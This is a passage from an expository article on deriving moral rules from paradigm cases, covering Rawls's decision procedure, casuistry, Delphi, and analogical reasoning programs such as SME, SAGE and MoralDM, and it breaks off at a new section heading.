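# Learning moral rules from clusters of paradigm cases

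## Cases, features, verdicts and rules

Learning moral rules from cases means starting with judgements about particular situations and working towards a general rule that gives the same judgements and also covers situations nobody has judged yet. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists all do this under different names. The approach appeals to them because people often agree about an act while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Two people who disagree about whether morality rests on consequences or duties may still agree that it is wrong to leave a friend stranded to earn a day's pay. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares the shaping of AI behaviour with legal reasoning, describes researchers who collect cases that people can agree on even where they would struggle to agree on broad principles. The researchers use these cases to guide a system's answers in new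 situations, much as a lawyer reasons from precedent.

A *case* is a described situation and act, written as a set of features. A *feature* is a property of the situation that may or may not bear on the judgement. The *verdict*, or *label*, is the moral judgement attached to the case, such as "wrong" or "permissible", and a *case base* is a stored collection of cases with their verdicts. A *paradigm case* is one whose verdict is clear enough to serve as a fixed point for judging other cases. Casuistry, the old practice of settling moral questions by comparing cases, relies on paradigm cases. A *rule* is a general statement that takes features as input and returns a verdict. The task is to find a short rule that returns the agreed verdict for every case in a case base and also decides further cases.

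The American philosopher John Rawls gave an early and exact version of it in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He imagined a group of competent judges giving considered verdicts on cases likely to arise in ordinary life. An "explication" of those verdicts is a set of principles such that any competent person who consciously applied them to the same cases would reach the same verdicts. It fails only if it gives no verdict on some case or contradicts the judges on one. Rawls also wanted as few principles as possible, since having a separate principle for each case would achieve nothing. The judges must not have used the principles to reach their verdicts, because then the test would be circular.

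*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) applies the same two conditions to a computer program that learns principles from ethicists' verdicts on pairs of actions. The principles must be complete, covering every example in which the ethicists prefer the first action to the second, and consistent, covering no example in which they prefer the second.

### A case base about broken promises

An invented case base makes this concrete. Its verdicts come from no survey, though most readers will probably accept them. Anna has promised to drive Ben to the station, and she does not do it. Four yes/no features describe what happened, always in this order:

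- E: an emergency requires her to break the promise.
- R: Ben, the promisee, has released her from it.
- S: Anna gains by breaking it.
- D: Ben relied on the promise, in the sense that he made his plans around it.

Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no turns each case into a four-digit code.

| E R S D | What happens | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0011 | Anna takes a paid shift instead; Ben was counting on the lift | wrong |
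| 0010 | Anna takes a paid shift; Ben had booked a taxi anyway | wrong |
| 0001 | Anna stays away on a whim and gains nothing; Ben was counting on the lift | wrong |
| 1001 | Anna rushes an injured neighbour to hospital; Ben was counting on the lift | permissible |
| 1000 | Anna rushes the neighbour to hospital; Ben had booked a taxi anyway | permissible |
| 0110 | Ben, who has a taxi, tells Anna not to bother; she takes the paid shift | permissible |
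| 0101 | Ben was counting on the lift but lets Anna off; she gains nothing | permissible |
| 1011 | Anna rushes the neighbour to hospital and gets paid for it; Ben was counting on the lift | permissible |

Theories of promising give some support to the choice of features. T. M. Scanlon's principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes in full, binds the promiser "in the absence of special justification" and unless the promisee consents to non-performance. An emergency is a plausible special justification, and release is the promisee's consent. The reliance feature comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who sees a promise as an invitation to rely on the promiser. Gain is included because an accuser would probably bring it up first.

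Four yes/no features allow 16 combinations. Someone who looks up each new case in the table can decide eight of them. The *coverage* of a rule or method is the share of possible cases for which it returns a verdict, right or wrong, so the table's coverage is one half.

All three wrong cases begin with 00, and every permissible case has a 1 in one of the first two digits. The whole table therefore fits the rule that breaking the promise is wrong if and only if there is neither an emergency nor a release (wrong ⇔ ¬E ∧ ¬R). The rule's coverage is 16 out of 16. For the eight combinations missing from the table, it gives "wrong" for 0000 and "permissible" for 0100, 0111, 1010, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111.

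A rule like this, with few features and few clauses, is a *sparse rule*. It can leave out S and D because each occurs in both wrong and permissible cases. It must include E and R, because cases 0011 and 1011 differ only in E and have opposite verdicts, as do 0001 and 0101, which differ only in R. Two cases that differ in only one feature are a *matched pair*, and comparing them is a standard way to find out which features affect the verdict.

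*Specificity* is the number of conditions that must hold before a rule applies. "Wrong if 0011" has four conditions, while the sparse rule needs two to return "wrong". Very specific rules are prone to *overfitting*, which means fitting the known verdicts so closely that the rule does worse on new cases. Most people would word the promise rule differently, saying that breaking a promise is wrong unless there is an emergency or a release. That makes it a *default rule*, one that holds unless a stated exception or a stronger rule defeats it. The two wordings give the same verdicts on these sixteen combinations, though the default wording leaves more obvious room for a third exception. A *cluster* is a group of cases that someone treats as alike, by their features, their structure or their verdicts. The three emergency cases form a cluster by feature, and the three wrong cases form one by verdict.

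A person could judge all sixteen combinations of four features without needing a rule, but twenty features have 1,048,576 combinations. Anderson and Anderson argue that an exhaustive list of right choices will probably be difficult or impossible to write, whereas a rule can be short because the choice depends on a smaller set of relevant features.

However, a rule can return a verdict for every combination even when the cases don't settle them all. In combination 0000, Anna stays away on a whim and gains nothing, and Ben had his taxi. The sparse rule returns "wrong", but no verdict in the table bears directly on that combination, and other rules that fit the same eight cases return "permissible". Anderson and Anderson rightly call a principle's results on untested cases provisional.

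The labels matter as much as the search for a rule, because changing one verdict can change the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reliance theories, on which a broken promise wrongs the promisee only if he suffers some loss or harm. Someone who holds that view would mark 0010 permissible, since Ben had a taxi coming. Then 0010 and 0011 would differ only in D and have opposite verdicts, so every rule that fits the cases would have to mention reliance. The shortest would be "wrong if and only if there is no emergency, no release, and the promisee relied on the promise".

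Coverage also depends on which features someone thought to write down. In *Methods of Ethics*, the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a promise whose circumstances have changed so much that keeping it would have quite different effects from those foreseen. He thought probably everyone would agree that the promisee ought to release the promiser. But if the promisee refuses, Sidgwick found it hard to decide how far the promiser remains bound, and he reported that opinions differ. If there is no emergency, the code for this case begins with 00. Because none of the four features covers changed circumstances, the sparse rule returns "wrong", just as it does for the paid shift.

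Anderson and Anderson treat this kind of trouble as useful. If two cases have the same features to the same degree and the ethicists judge them differently, then either one of the judgements is mistaken or the cases differ in some way that the description has missed. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicists can resolve it by adding a feature or by distinguishing more degrees of an old one. (GenEth stores features as whole numbers, so a danger can be slight or grave, where the promise example has only yes and no.)

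### Describing, finding what is right, and guiding

Some people want this procedure to describe how people judge, some want it to find out what is right, and some want it to produce a guide that a person or a machine can use. The same case base and even the same rule may serve all three aims, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

Delphi, an AI system built to predict moral judgements, takes the descriptive approach. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. It labelled killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". On held-out examples, its output matched the annotators' labels 92.8% of the time. An earlier paper on the system, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), distinguishes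 "People think abandoning babies is bad", which states a fact about existing beliefs, from "Abandoning babies is bad", which tells people how to behave. Delphi's designers meant it to capture facts of the first kind.

A figure like 92.8% measures only how often outputs match labels. Suppose everyone in some town thinks it fine to break a promise to a foreigner. If we add "the promisee is a foreigner" to the four features and collect the town's verdicts, a good learner will find that breaking a promise is wrong if and only if there is no emergency, no release and no foreign promisee. It could score 100% by reproducing the town's prejudice. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators were mostly educated white Americans and that a model that generalises from crowdsourced morality is open to the crowd's shared prejudices. They released the judgements without necessarily endorsing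 them as correct.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formally distinguish describing a population's moral judgements from applying a norm. Describing a population π means predicting P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgements j that its members would give on a moral question q. Applying a norm means taking a question q and a moral theory T and producing a judgement j with a justification r that validly derives j from T's principles and the morally relevant features of q. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other, since a system may match the distribution without producing a valid derivation, or validly derive its verdicts from a theory that the population rejects. A valid derivation also does not show that its conclusion is right, because it assumes T.

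Two people can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Both may mark 0011 wrong, one thinking of Ben on the kerb and the other of Anna's promise. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore compares people with language models on two separate measures: whether they give an item the same label, and whether they offer similar moral reasons for it.

The difference between the aims is clearest when the judges disagree. A good model of a population reproduces the split, but someone looking for the right answer cannot accept opposite verdicts on the same case. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) criticised Delphi on these grounds in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They argued that even a model with very low error only mimics the population that supplied its data, and that the average judgement is a poor substitute for ethics, which people form and revise through debate and dissent. They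 added that a system which gives moral verdicts is prescribing, whatever its builders call it. The last point seems fair as a warning about how people will take the output, but it does not show that predicting judgements is a bad way to study them.

People's verdicts can still be evidence of what is right. Rawls used them this way, but with extra premises. He admitted only judges with certain qualities (reasonable, informed, able to imagine other people's interests) and only their verdicts on real conflicts in which they had no personal stake. He presumed in favour of principles that reproduced such verdicts, but the principles had to pass further tests. Competent judges had to accept them after open criticism, and the principles had to settle existing disputes and new hard cases in a way that nearly all such judges could accept. Finally, judges had to be willing to give up some of their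 verdicts when these conflicted with the principles. In Rawls's example, people often condemn others for character traits that those others could not have chosen to lack, but when someone points out the rule against doing so, they frequently withdraw the verdict and keep the rule.

A purely descriptive project cannot apply that last test. If Delphi returns "permissible" where the annotators wrote "wrong", such a project counts this as Delphi's error, whereas Rawls's procedure allows that the annotators may be mistaken. Rawls later developed the idea into reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of argument and theory. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale implementation of the 1951 proposal, though they accept that it does not complete this mutual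 adjustment. Delphi follows the proposal less closely than they claim, since Rawls asked for principles that an average competent person could grasp in ordinary language, and a network with 11 billion parameters does not supply any.

Not everyone agrees that verdicts deserve even provisional trust. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that empirical research on moral intuitions, including the psychologist Joshua Greene's, undermines the practice of treating intuitions as data for testing principles. *Fresh Air?* examines his argument. If he is right, the promise table supports the sparse rule as a summary of what people think but gives no reason to believe the rule.

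A true moral rule may still be a poor guide to action. Anna may have no idea whether Ben booked a taxi, so a rule that depends on reliance could be of little help to her that morning, while the sparse rule depends only on facts she can probably find out. Knowing how many people hold each opinion may not help her much either. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi, considers what a machine should do on learning that 70% of annotators think an act right and 30% think it wrong, and finds no obvious answer. It cites a survey in which most respondents preferred an autonomous vehicle to run over overweight people rather than athletes. The survey may report opinion accurately, but few people would want a car to act on that preference.

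*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separately asks a language model whether it is right to report in a given dilemma, whether people do report, and whether the model itself does. The second question is about what people do, not what they judge right, so a description of "people" should specify which of the two it covers.

Anderson and Anderson want explicit principles to guide a machine's actions. These principles would come from a consensus of ethicists, and an engineer could trace each of the machine's choices back to the cases behind it. They also hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, so on their view a guide can be better if it doesn't cover every case. For example, the machine would leave it to people to decide whether Sidgwick's promiser must keep his word after circumstances have completely changed.

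## What makes a case a paradigm

Hardly anyone needs an argument to see that Anna does wrong when she takes a paid shift and leaves Ben waiting for his lift (case 0011). The bioethicist Albert Jonsen treated this kind of obviousness as the mark of a paradigm. *Casuistry as bioethical method* (Braunack-Mayer, 2001) quotes his definition of a paradigm case as one with clear circumstances, an unambiguous maxim and weak rebuttals "in the minds of almost any observer". A *maxim* is a short moral rule for cases of one kind, such as "keep your promises". A *rebuttal* is a reason to think that the maxim does not settle the case, and Anna's only one is that she wanted the money.

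A typical case is a common one, but it may not be a paradigm. Most broken promises are probably small, such as forgetting to phone someone on Sunday, and people may disagree about whether that is wrong at all. A paradigm can also be rare. Few people ever witness a murder, but almost everyone agrees that an unprovoked killing is wrong.

A paradigm case has authority only as long as people find it clear, whereas a legal precedent gets its authority from the court that decided it. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, and for decades lower courts had to follow the decision whether or not their judges thought it just. Even so, *The New Casuistry* (Tremblay, 1999) points out that casuists like to compare their method with the common law, because both argue by analogy from settled cases.

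A mental prototype is the example that comes to mind first when someone hears the name of a category. "Bird" makes most people think of something like a robin rather than a penguin, and "theft" makes them think of a burglar. A case can be a paradigm without being a prototype. Emptying a pension fund through false accounts is as clearly wrong as burglary, though fewer people would think of it first. A case can also be a prototype without being a paradigm. A man at a roulette wheel may be everyone's picture of gambling, but people disagree about whether he is doing anything wrong.

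### From the clear case to the doubtful one

Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin revived casuistry in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Their work on a government commission had convinced them that starting from cases gets better results than applying general principles. The book is mostly history. The classical casuists, mainly Catholic theologians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, left almost no account of their method, so Jonsen and Toulmin had to infer it from the cases the casuists resolved. In his encyclopedia entry *Casuistry* (1995), Jonsen credits the basic idea to the Spanish canon lawyer Martin Azpilcueta, whose 1556 handbook for confessors covered each kind of sin by moving from the obvious cases to the complicated ones.

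On Jonsen's account, the casuist first decides what sort of question the case raises, which he calls its topic. For hospital cases, his topics are medical indications, the patient's preferences, quality of life, and contextual matters such as cost. She writes down the circumstances, meaning who did what, when, where and how, and looks for the maxim that fits them. Then she finds a paradigm with the same maxim and arranges other cases after it, each a little less like the paradigm than the one before. At every step she asks whether the new circumstance is a good enough reason to depart from the maxim. Jonsen's papers differ on whether to start with the topic or the paradigm, as Braunack-Mayer notes, but they all arrange cases this way.

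Jonsen illustrates this with killing. The prohibition holds most obviously for a vicious, unprovoked attack on someone who has done no harm. If the victim kills the attacker to save his own life, the prohibition allows an exception. Other cases are harder, such as one in which the attacker has already dropped his knife or only threatened a beating. Jonsen thinks the casuist can be nearly certain about the paradigm but only more or less confident about cases further from it. No formula settles the cases furthest from it, which call for what Aristotle named *phronesis*, the practical wisdom of an experienced person who can see what matters in the situation.

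Usury, a question that occupied theologians for centuries, is an example of the method. *Usury Redux* (Burke, 2020), a summary of a history by John T. Noonan, defines usury as the sin of taking interest on a loan without a just title, or ground for claiming the money. The clear case is a lender who has idle money, gets all of it back on time and charges extra merely for having lent it. The maxim is to take back no more than you lent.

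| Case | New circumstance | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lender with idle money charges a neighbour for a loan | None | Usury |
| The loan leaves the lender too short of cash to get an early discount on a registration fee, and she charges the neighbour the difference | The loan caused a loss | Permissible |
| The lender takes the money out of his business and charges the profit he would have made with it | The loan prevented a gain | Disputed, later permissible |
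| An investor joins a partnership, pays his partner to insure his money, and sells the partner his uncertain profits for a fixed yearly sum | On paper there is no loan | Disputed |

The registration fee is a modern example from the Institute for Human Ecology's *A Thomistic Approach to Usury*. It departs from the paradigm, but the verdict is still clear because the case is close to a different paradigm, compensating someone for a loss one has caused. Forgone profit is the first circumstance that raises real doubt. Thomas Aquinas let lenders recover a loss but not forgone profit, because he held that nobody should sell what he does not yet have and may never get. Later theologians let lenders recover both, reasoning that this only compensates them for what the loan cost them. The Institute for Human Ecology describes a consensus on this that lasted several hundred years.

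The last row, known as the triple contract, is harder. A partnership, an insurance policy and a sale can each be lawful, but someone who combines them gets his money back with a fixed return, just as a usurer does. A casuist therefore has to keep comparing cases with the paradigm, because if she compares each one only with its nearest neighbour, she could end up approving what she first condemned.

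Apart from the triple contract, these cases support a default rule that charging for a loan is wrong unless the charge compensates the lender for a loss or forgone profit that the loan caused. Noonan's definition is shorter only because "just title" stands for the whole list of exceptions. Jonsen and Toulmin expected moral rules to have such exceptions. Their book's definition of casuistry, as quoted by Braunack-Mayer, calls these rules "general but not universal or invariable" because they hold with certainty only in typical conditions.

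### A commission that agreed on cases

The US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which impressed Jonsen and Toulmin, worked out recommendations on medical and behavioural research in the 1970s. Its eleven members came from medicine, psychology, law, philosophy, theology and public life. By Jonsen and Toulmin's account, they saw particular questions in much the same way and could agree on what to recommend, but "went their separate ways" as soon as they debated the principles that were meant to give the reasons for it.

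Introductions to casuistry often repeat this story, but it is weak evidence. Braunack-Mayer objects that the commissioners were a select group, that they argued about problems most people never face, and that we know what went on only through two participants who favoured casuistry. The commission did not give up on principles either. Tom Beauchamp, who defends a principle-based approach to medical ethics, says that it struggled with them from 1974 onwards, and its best-known product, the Belmont Report, names three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. At most, the episode shows that agreement on cases may come before agreement on principles, and more easily.

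Braunack-Mayer interviewed 15 general practitioners in South Australia about ethical problems in their work, to find better evidence. The 13 usable interviews contained 84 anecdotes. The doctors did compare cases. One believed that a doctor should be honest but refused to tell patients how many months they had left. He defended this exception with the story of a woman with lung cancer who was still alive two and a half years after a hospital told her she had a few months to live.

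The main thing the doctors lacked was paradigms. A casuist's paradigm is usually a public case that many people have argued over, like that of Karen Ann Quinlan, whose father went to court in the 1970s so that doctors could take her off a ventilator. The doctors in the study relied on private stories that few colleagues had heard, and two of the thirteen said with regret that they never discussed ethical issues with colleagues. The study suggests that people find it natural to argue from cases and much less natural to check the cases they start from, though thirteen volunteers can't show how people in general reason.

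### When a verdict deserves trust

In his 1951 paper, Rawls required much more than agreement. His competent judges had to have at least average intelligence. They had to be informed, which meant knowing the ordinary facts of the world, including the usual consequences of common actions. They also had to be reasonable, which meant looking for reasons on both sides, changing their minds when the evidence changed and trying to allow for their own prejudices. Rawls did not select judges by their opinions, because that would decide the result in advance. He also rejected ideologies that reserve moral insight for one race or class.

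A verdict needs a real conflict and a judge who has no personal stake in it and no punishment to fear for what he decides. The judge must have looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak. He must also feel certain of his verdict, and there must be evidence that competent judges at other times and places reach the same one on similar cases.

These conditions matter most when everyone agrees. In the town where everybody thinks it is fine to break a promise to a foreigner, that verdict passes Jonsen's test for a paradigm if all the observers live there. But it fails Rawls's test because the townspeople profit from it, nobody has asked the foreigners, and judges elsewhere disagree.

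The casuists had a more permissive standard for doubtful cases. Under *probabilism*, which leading Jesuits defended in the seventeenth century, a person could act on any opinion supported by solid arguments and respected authors. M. W. F. Stone explains in another encyclopedia entry that this applied even if the opposite opinion was more probable. Critics complained that a casuist could find an authority for almost anything, and the mathematician Blaise Pascal made the charge famous in his *Provincial Letters* (1656). Jonsen replies that Pascal took cases out of context and chose only those that suited him. Even so, the critics had a point, because an expert's support is a weak test of an opinion when people can choose which expert to follow.

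Anyone who builds a case base has to decide whether to take the labels from ethicists, as GenEth does, or from the public. In the approach Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) propose in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, experts choose the features, members of the public say which action they prefer in each dilemma, and a program extracts a rule from the majority's verdicts. The experts keep oversight because the public can be biased or badly informed, and a majority can impose its interests on a minority. But experts tend to have least to offer on the hardest questions. Awad and colleagues cite a German ethics committee on automated vehicles, which prohibited offsetting victims against one another and then immediately added that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Where experts cannot agree, Awad and colleagues suggest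 using citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker, partly because people may accept the result more readily.

They tried this on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a driverless car should spare. About 1,200 people had given some 15,500 answers. Most users of the site were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and Awad and colleagues say that a nationally representative sample would be better. Even with a better sample, the answers would have a bigger problem by Rawls's standard, because the dilemmas are imaginary and nobody answering them has looked into any facts or heard from anyone involved.

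In all 16 dilemmas, the majority spared the people who were crossing the road legally. Although a rule with that one condition would fit every verdict, the program's general rule also contains conditions on how many women, men and young people each action spares. The public supplied the verdicts, but the people who wrote the descriptions made gender and age available as reasons by including them among the features. The German guidelines that Awad and colleagues quote prohibit any distinction on those grounds.

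The labels also affected the rule the program produced. The researchers invented a policy, "Spare legal adults and most children", and used it to relabel the same dilemmas. The new labels differed from the public's in only four dilemmas, all involving children, but the program produced a different rule.

### Who picks the paradigms

The choice of paradigm can settle the answer in the same way. Suppose a sixteen-year-old girl refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. Most doctors would say that they must respect such a refusal from a clear-minded adult, and the girl is only two years younger than an adult. Most would also say that they must override parents who refuse a transfusion for their baby, and the girl is still a minor. Both lines of cases are orderly, but starting from the adult leads to respecting the girl's refusal, and starting from the baby leads to overriding it.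 It helps to compare her with both and ask whether her understanding is closer to the adult's or the baby's, but somebody still has to decide that understanding is what matters.

The philosopher John Arras is one of the best-known critics of the new casuistry. In *Getting Down to Cases*, he says the morally significant cases are difficult to separate out, and he questions how casuists deal with indeterminacy and consensus. Jonsen concedes part of this when he admits that the selection of paradigms has "theoretical presuppositions". This is a large concession because, if people can agree on cases only after somebody has used a theory to choose them, their agreement depends more on theory than the story of the commission suggests.

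Starting from obvious cases may also leave out whole subjects. A reviewer of *The Abuse of Casuistry* complained that casuists have often been insensitive to "macro-ethical" questions, the kind that voters face at every election. Most people can see at once why it is wrong to leave a friend stranded, but explaining why a tax is unfair may take pages. A case base limited to obvious cases will probably contain many more about stranded friends than about unfair taxes.

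Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, turns the worry about bad starting points into an argument against any system that learns its morality entirely from examples. Such a system would believe the opposite moral verdicts just as readily if its data contained them, so if its beliefs are true, it is because it happened to receive good data. Philosophers call this epistemic luck, and on Olson's view a belief that is true by such luck is not moral knowledge. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was soon calling feminism a "cult" and a "cancer". Microsoft withdrew it the same day.

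The argument does not show that any particular rule is false. What decent parents teach a child about hitting her brother is true even though she is lucky to have them. But the argument applies to casuistry as much as to software if casuists simply adopt the paradigms of the place where they live.

Casuists can reply that later cases correct bad starting points. The classical casuists read one another's books closely and constantly criticised them, and Jonsen's *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* (1991) uses the word "kinetics" for how new circumstances can turn a marginal case into a paradigm. In the prejudiced town, someone might describe a townsman who travels abroad and whose host leaves him stranded at the station. The townspeople will call that wrong. If they have been excusing broken promises whenever the promisee is away from his own country, they now have two conflicting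 verdicts and must give one up. But if they have been excusing them whenever "the promisee is not one of us", the verdicts don't conflict and the case gives them no reason to reconsider. Revision depends on how people describe the cases and on whether they are willing to give up a verdict.

Olson prefers to give the learner a small set of moral axioms in advance, such as one against harming others, and let it learn the rest from people. It could learn the custom of wearing a suit to a meeting this way, because a custom rests only on what people do. If a troll told it that some group deserves hatred, it would record the claim as evidence of what some people think but would not adopt it.

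Olson also proposes a test, borrowed from psychologists who ask children whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. The learner first trains on ordinary labels, then on the same cases with the labels reversed, along with spurious exceptions such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop". Its verdicts on conventions should change while its moral verdicts stay the same. Olson did not run the test, and passing it would show only that the moral verdicts are stable. A system with the axiom that foreigners count for less would be just as resistant to better data. Somebody also has to sort the cases into moral and conventional before the test begins, and some people would disagree with Olson's decision to class a boy entering a girls' bathroom as a breach of convention.

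Olson himself raises a related objection, that the fixed principles also come from someone, so his method may simply rank the programmer's opinion above the public's. He answers that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of any one society. That seems right, but abstract principles also give less guidance on their own. To follow "do not harm others", one has to know what counts as harm, and Olson accepts that a machine would need a lot of experience of the world to learn this. If it gets that experience in the town, it may learn that leaving a foreigner at the station does him no harm, and then the principle will never protect him.

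## When two cases count as alike

Comparing the sixteen-year-old patient with an adult and a baby helps only if we can say which she is more like. Casuists mostly leave that to experience and good judgement, but computer scientists who want a program to reason from cases have to define similarity precisely enough to calculate it.

Two cases from a 2007 study by the psychologists Waldmann and Dieterich show why it is difficult to decide when cases count as alike. In both, a bomb in a restaurant threatens to kill nine guests. In the first, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the second, someone could throw a guest onto the bomb, which would kill that guest and save the nine. Participants generally accepted throwing the bomb and rejected throwing the guest, even though one person dies and nine live either way.

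The cases have a strong *surface likeness*, meaning that they contain the same sorts of things: a restaurant, a bomb, a throw, nine people saved and one killed. If we gave each ingredient a yes/no feature, as in the promise table, both cases would get the same code, and no rule using those features could give them different verdicts. The cases differ in *structure*, the relations between the ingredients. When the bomb lands on the patio, the nine survive because it is gone, and they would also survive if the patio were empty, but when the guest lands on the bomb, they survive only because of what happens to him.

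The principle of double effect permits harm that is a side effect of preventing a greater harm, and forbids causing harm as a means of preventing a greater one. By this test, throwing the bomb is more like switching a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person, than like throwing the guest. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, acknowledge that some later findings seem to contradict the principle, but use it as the simplest account of people's verdicts on cases like these.

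### Matching relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that people draw an analogy by lining up the relations in two descriptions. The Structure Mapping Engine (SME), a program based on her theory, takes two cases written as logical statements and pairs each person, object and statement in one with at most one in the other. For the trolley and the first bomb case, it might pair the trolley with the bomb, the side track with the patio, and the person on the track with the guest outside. Anything that one case states and the other lacks becomes a *candidate inference*. If the trolley case includes the verdict that switching the trolley is right, one candidate inference is that throwing the bomb is right too. SME also scores the match, and the score depends most on shared statements about other statements, such as "the throw caused the death".

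Running SME on every case in a large memory would take far too long, and people presumably don't do anything like it. A second program, MAC/FAC, therefore summarises each case by the kinds of things and relations it contains, picks up to three stored cases whose summaries are closest to the new case's, and runs SME only on those. Human memory seems to work in a similar way. Surface likeness makes a story more likely to come to mind, but structural likeness best predicts whether people will draw conclusions from it. Anyone who knows one of the bomb cases and meets the other will therefore probably recall the wrong precedent.

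The Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine (SAGE) deals with this by merging similar cases into an abstract one. It handles each new case as follows:

1. It uses MAC/FAC to retrieve the most similar stored item, which may be a single case or the result of an earlier merger.
2. If the similarity score is above a threshold, it merges the new case with that item. Otherwise it stores the new case separately, and a later case may merge with it.
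3. In a merger, it replaces particulars that correspond but differ, such as the bomb and the trolley, with an abstract entity, which we might call "the threat".
4. It gives each fact a frequency, the share of the merged cases that contain it.
5. In later comparisons, it ignores facts whose frequency is below a cutoff.

A *generalisation* is a cluster of cases with a similar structure. Suppose SAGE receives three permissible acts, each of which kills one bystander: throwing the bomb on to the patio (nine saved), switching a trolley on to a side track (five saved), and steering a runaway lorry into a side street (twelve saved). Each case has eight facts. To keep the arithmetic simple, the score here is the share of the new case's facts that have a match. The threshold is 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.6.

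SAGE stores the bomb case by itself because it has no other case to compare it with. The trolley case matches it on five facts out of eight, a score of 0.625, so SAGE merges the two. The five shared facts now have a frequency of 1, and the other six have 0.5, which is below the cutoff. The lorry case matches the five remaining facts and scores 0.625 again, so SAGE adds it to the merged case.

| Fact | Cases that contain it | Frequency | Used from now on? |
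| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The act saves a group | All three | 1 | Yes |
| The act kills one person | All three | 1 | Yes |
| The agent moves the threat | All three | 1 | Yes |
| The death does nothing to save the group | All three | 1 | Yes |
| The act is permissible | All three | 1 | Yes |
| The threat is a vehicle | Trolley, lorry | 0.67 | Yes |
| The threat is a bomb | Bomb | 0.33 | No |
| The place is a restaurant, a railway or a street | One each | 0.33 each | No |
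| Nine, five or twelve people are in danger | One each | 0.33 each | No |

"The threat is a vehicle" remains, although it is irrelevant to the verdict. A fourth case about poison gas would reduce its frequency to 0.5 and remove it.

Suppose someone asks about throwing the guest on to the bomb. Apart from its verdict, this case has seven facts: the act saves a group, it kills one person, the agent moves a person, the death is what saves the group, the threat is a bomb, the place is a restaurant, and nine people are in danger. It shares five of these with the original patio case but only four with the better precedent, the case of pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people. A program that compares single cases by this score will therefore choose the patio case and answer "permissible". The generalisation leaves out the bomb, the restaurant and the number nine, so it shares only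 two facts with the new case and ranks below the pushing case.

### A test on eight dilemmas

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) described MoralDM, a program that models how people decide moral dilemmas. MoralDM combined hand-written rules with analogies to solved cases, and compared each new dilemma with every case in its memory. Blass and Forbus added MAC/FAC and SAGE to test whether generalisations would work better than the cases themselves.

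Blass and Forbus used eight dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich's study, in four easily confused pairs like the two bomb cases. In one case of each pair the harm is a side effect, and in the other it is the means. Every dilemma therefore had three others with the same structure and four with the opposite one. They counted the majority answer in the original study as correct. For each dilemma, they trained the program on each of the 127 non-empty subsets of the other seven. They compared four ways of finding a precedent: searching only generalisations, only stored cases, or both together, and matching the dilemma exhaustively against every stored case.

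Searching generalisations alone did exactly as well as the exhaustive comparison. With up to four training cases, it made no reliable difference whether the program searched generalisations, cases or both. With five to seven, searching generalisations alone did better than the other two methods and found an acceptable match in fewer attempts. When tested on each dilemma after learning from the other seven, the program solved all eight with generalisations but only 75% with stored cases alone.

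Stored cases had reached nearly 100% with a library of four before falling to 75%. In the supplement to *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus explain that the program retrieves up to three cases, then tries once more if none fits. With four cases in the library, it has probably looked at all of them by the second attempt. With seven, misleading cases can use up both attempts. Blass and Forbus expect stored cases to improve steadily in larger libraries, so the drop may be due more to the very small size of the experiment than to reasoning from single cases.

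The program could fail only by giving no answer. If a match implied anything that contradicted the program's existing information about the new dilemma, the program rejected the match and tried another. The reported accuracy therefore measures the share of dilemmas the program answered. This check also explains why exhaustive comparison did better than in the original MoralDM, which never got above 75% on the same dilemmas.

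The check worked so well because the researchers had supplied both a justification for the verdict in each training case and rules for working out the corresponding facts about new dilemmas. Each justification consisted of eight conditions. For the patio case, one condition was that throwing the bomb prevents a bad outcome, and another was that the harm it causes is not the means of preventing it. The justifications for the two bomb cases differed only in the condition about means. The rules, written in advance, determined facts about each new dilemma such as whether a choice breaks a prohibition like the one on killing, how many people it affects, whether it is an act or an omission, and whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

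Blass and Forbus say that their program followed the principle of double effect without being given it explicitly. The program wasn't given the principle as a whole, but it had every part of it and only had to find a precedent in which the parts fitted together in the same way. They call the results preliminary and suggest that a future system might learn the relevant facts as well. The experiment supports the narrower claim that merging cases makes it easier to find the right precedent among confusing ones.

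### Court cases without reasons

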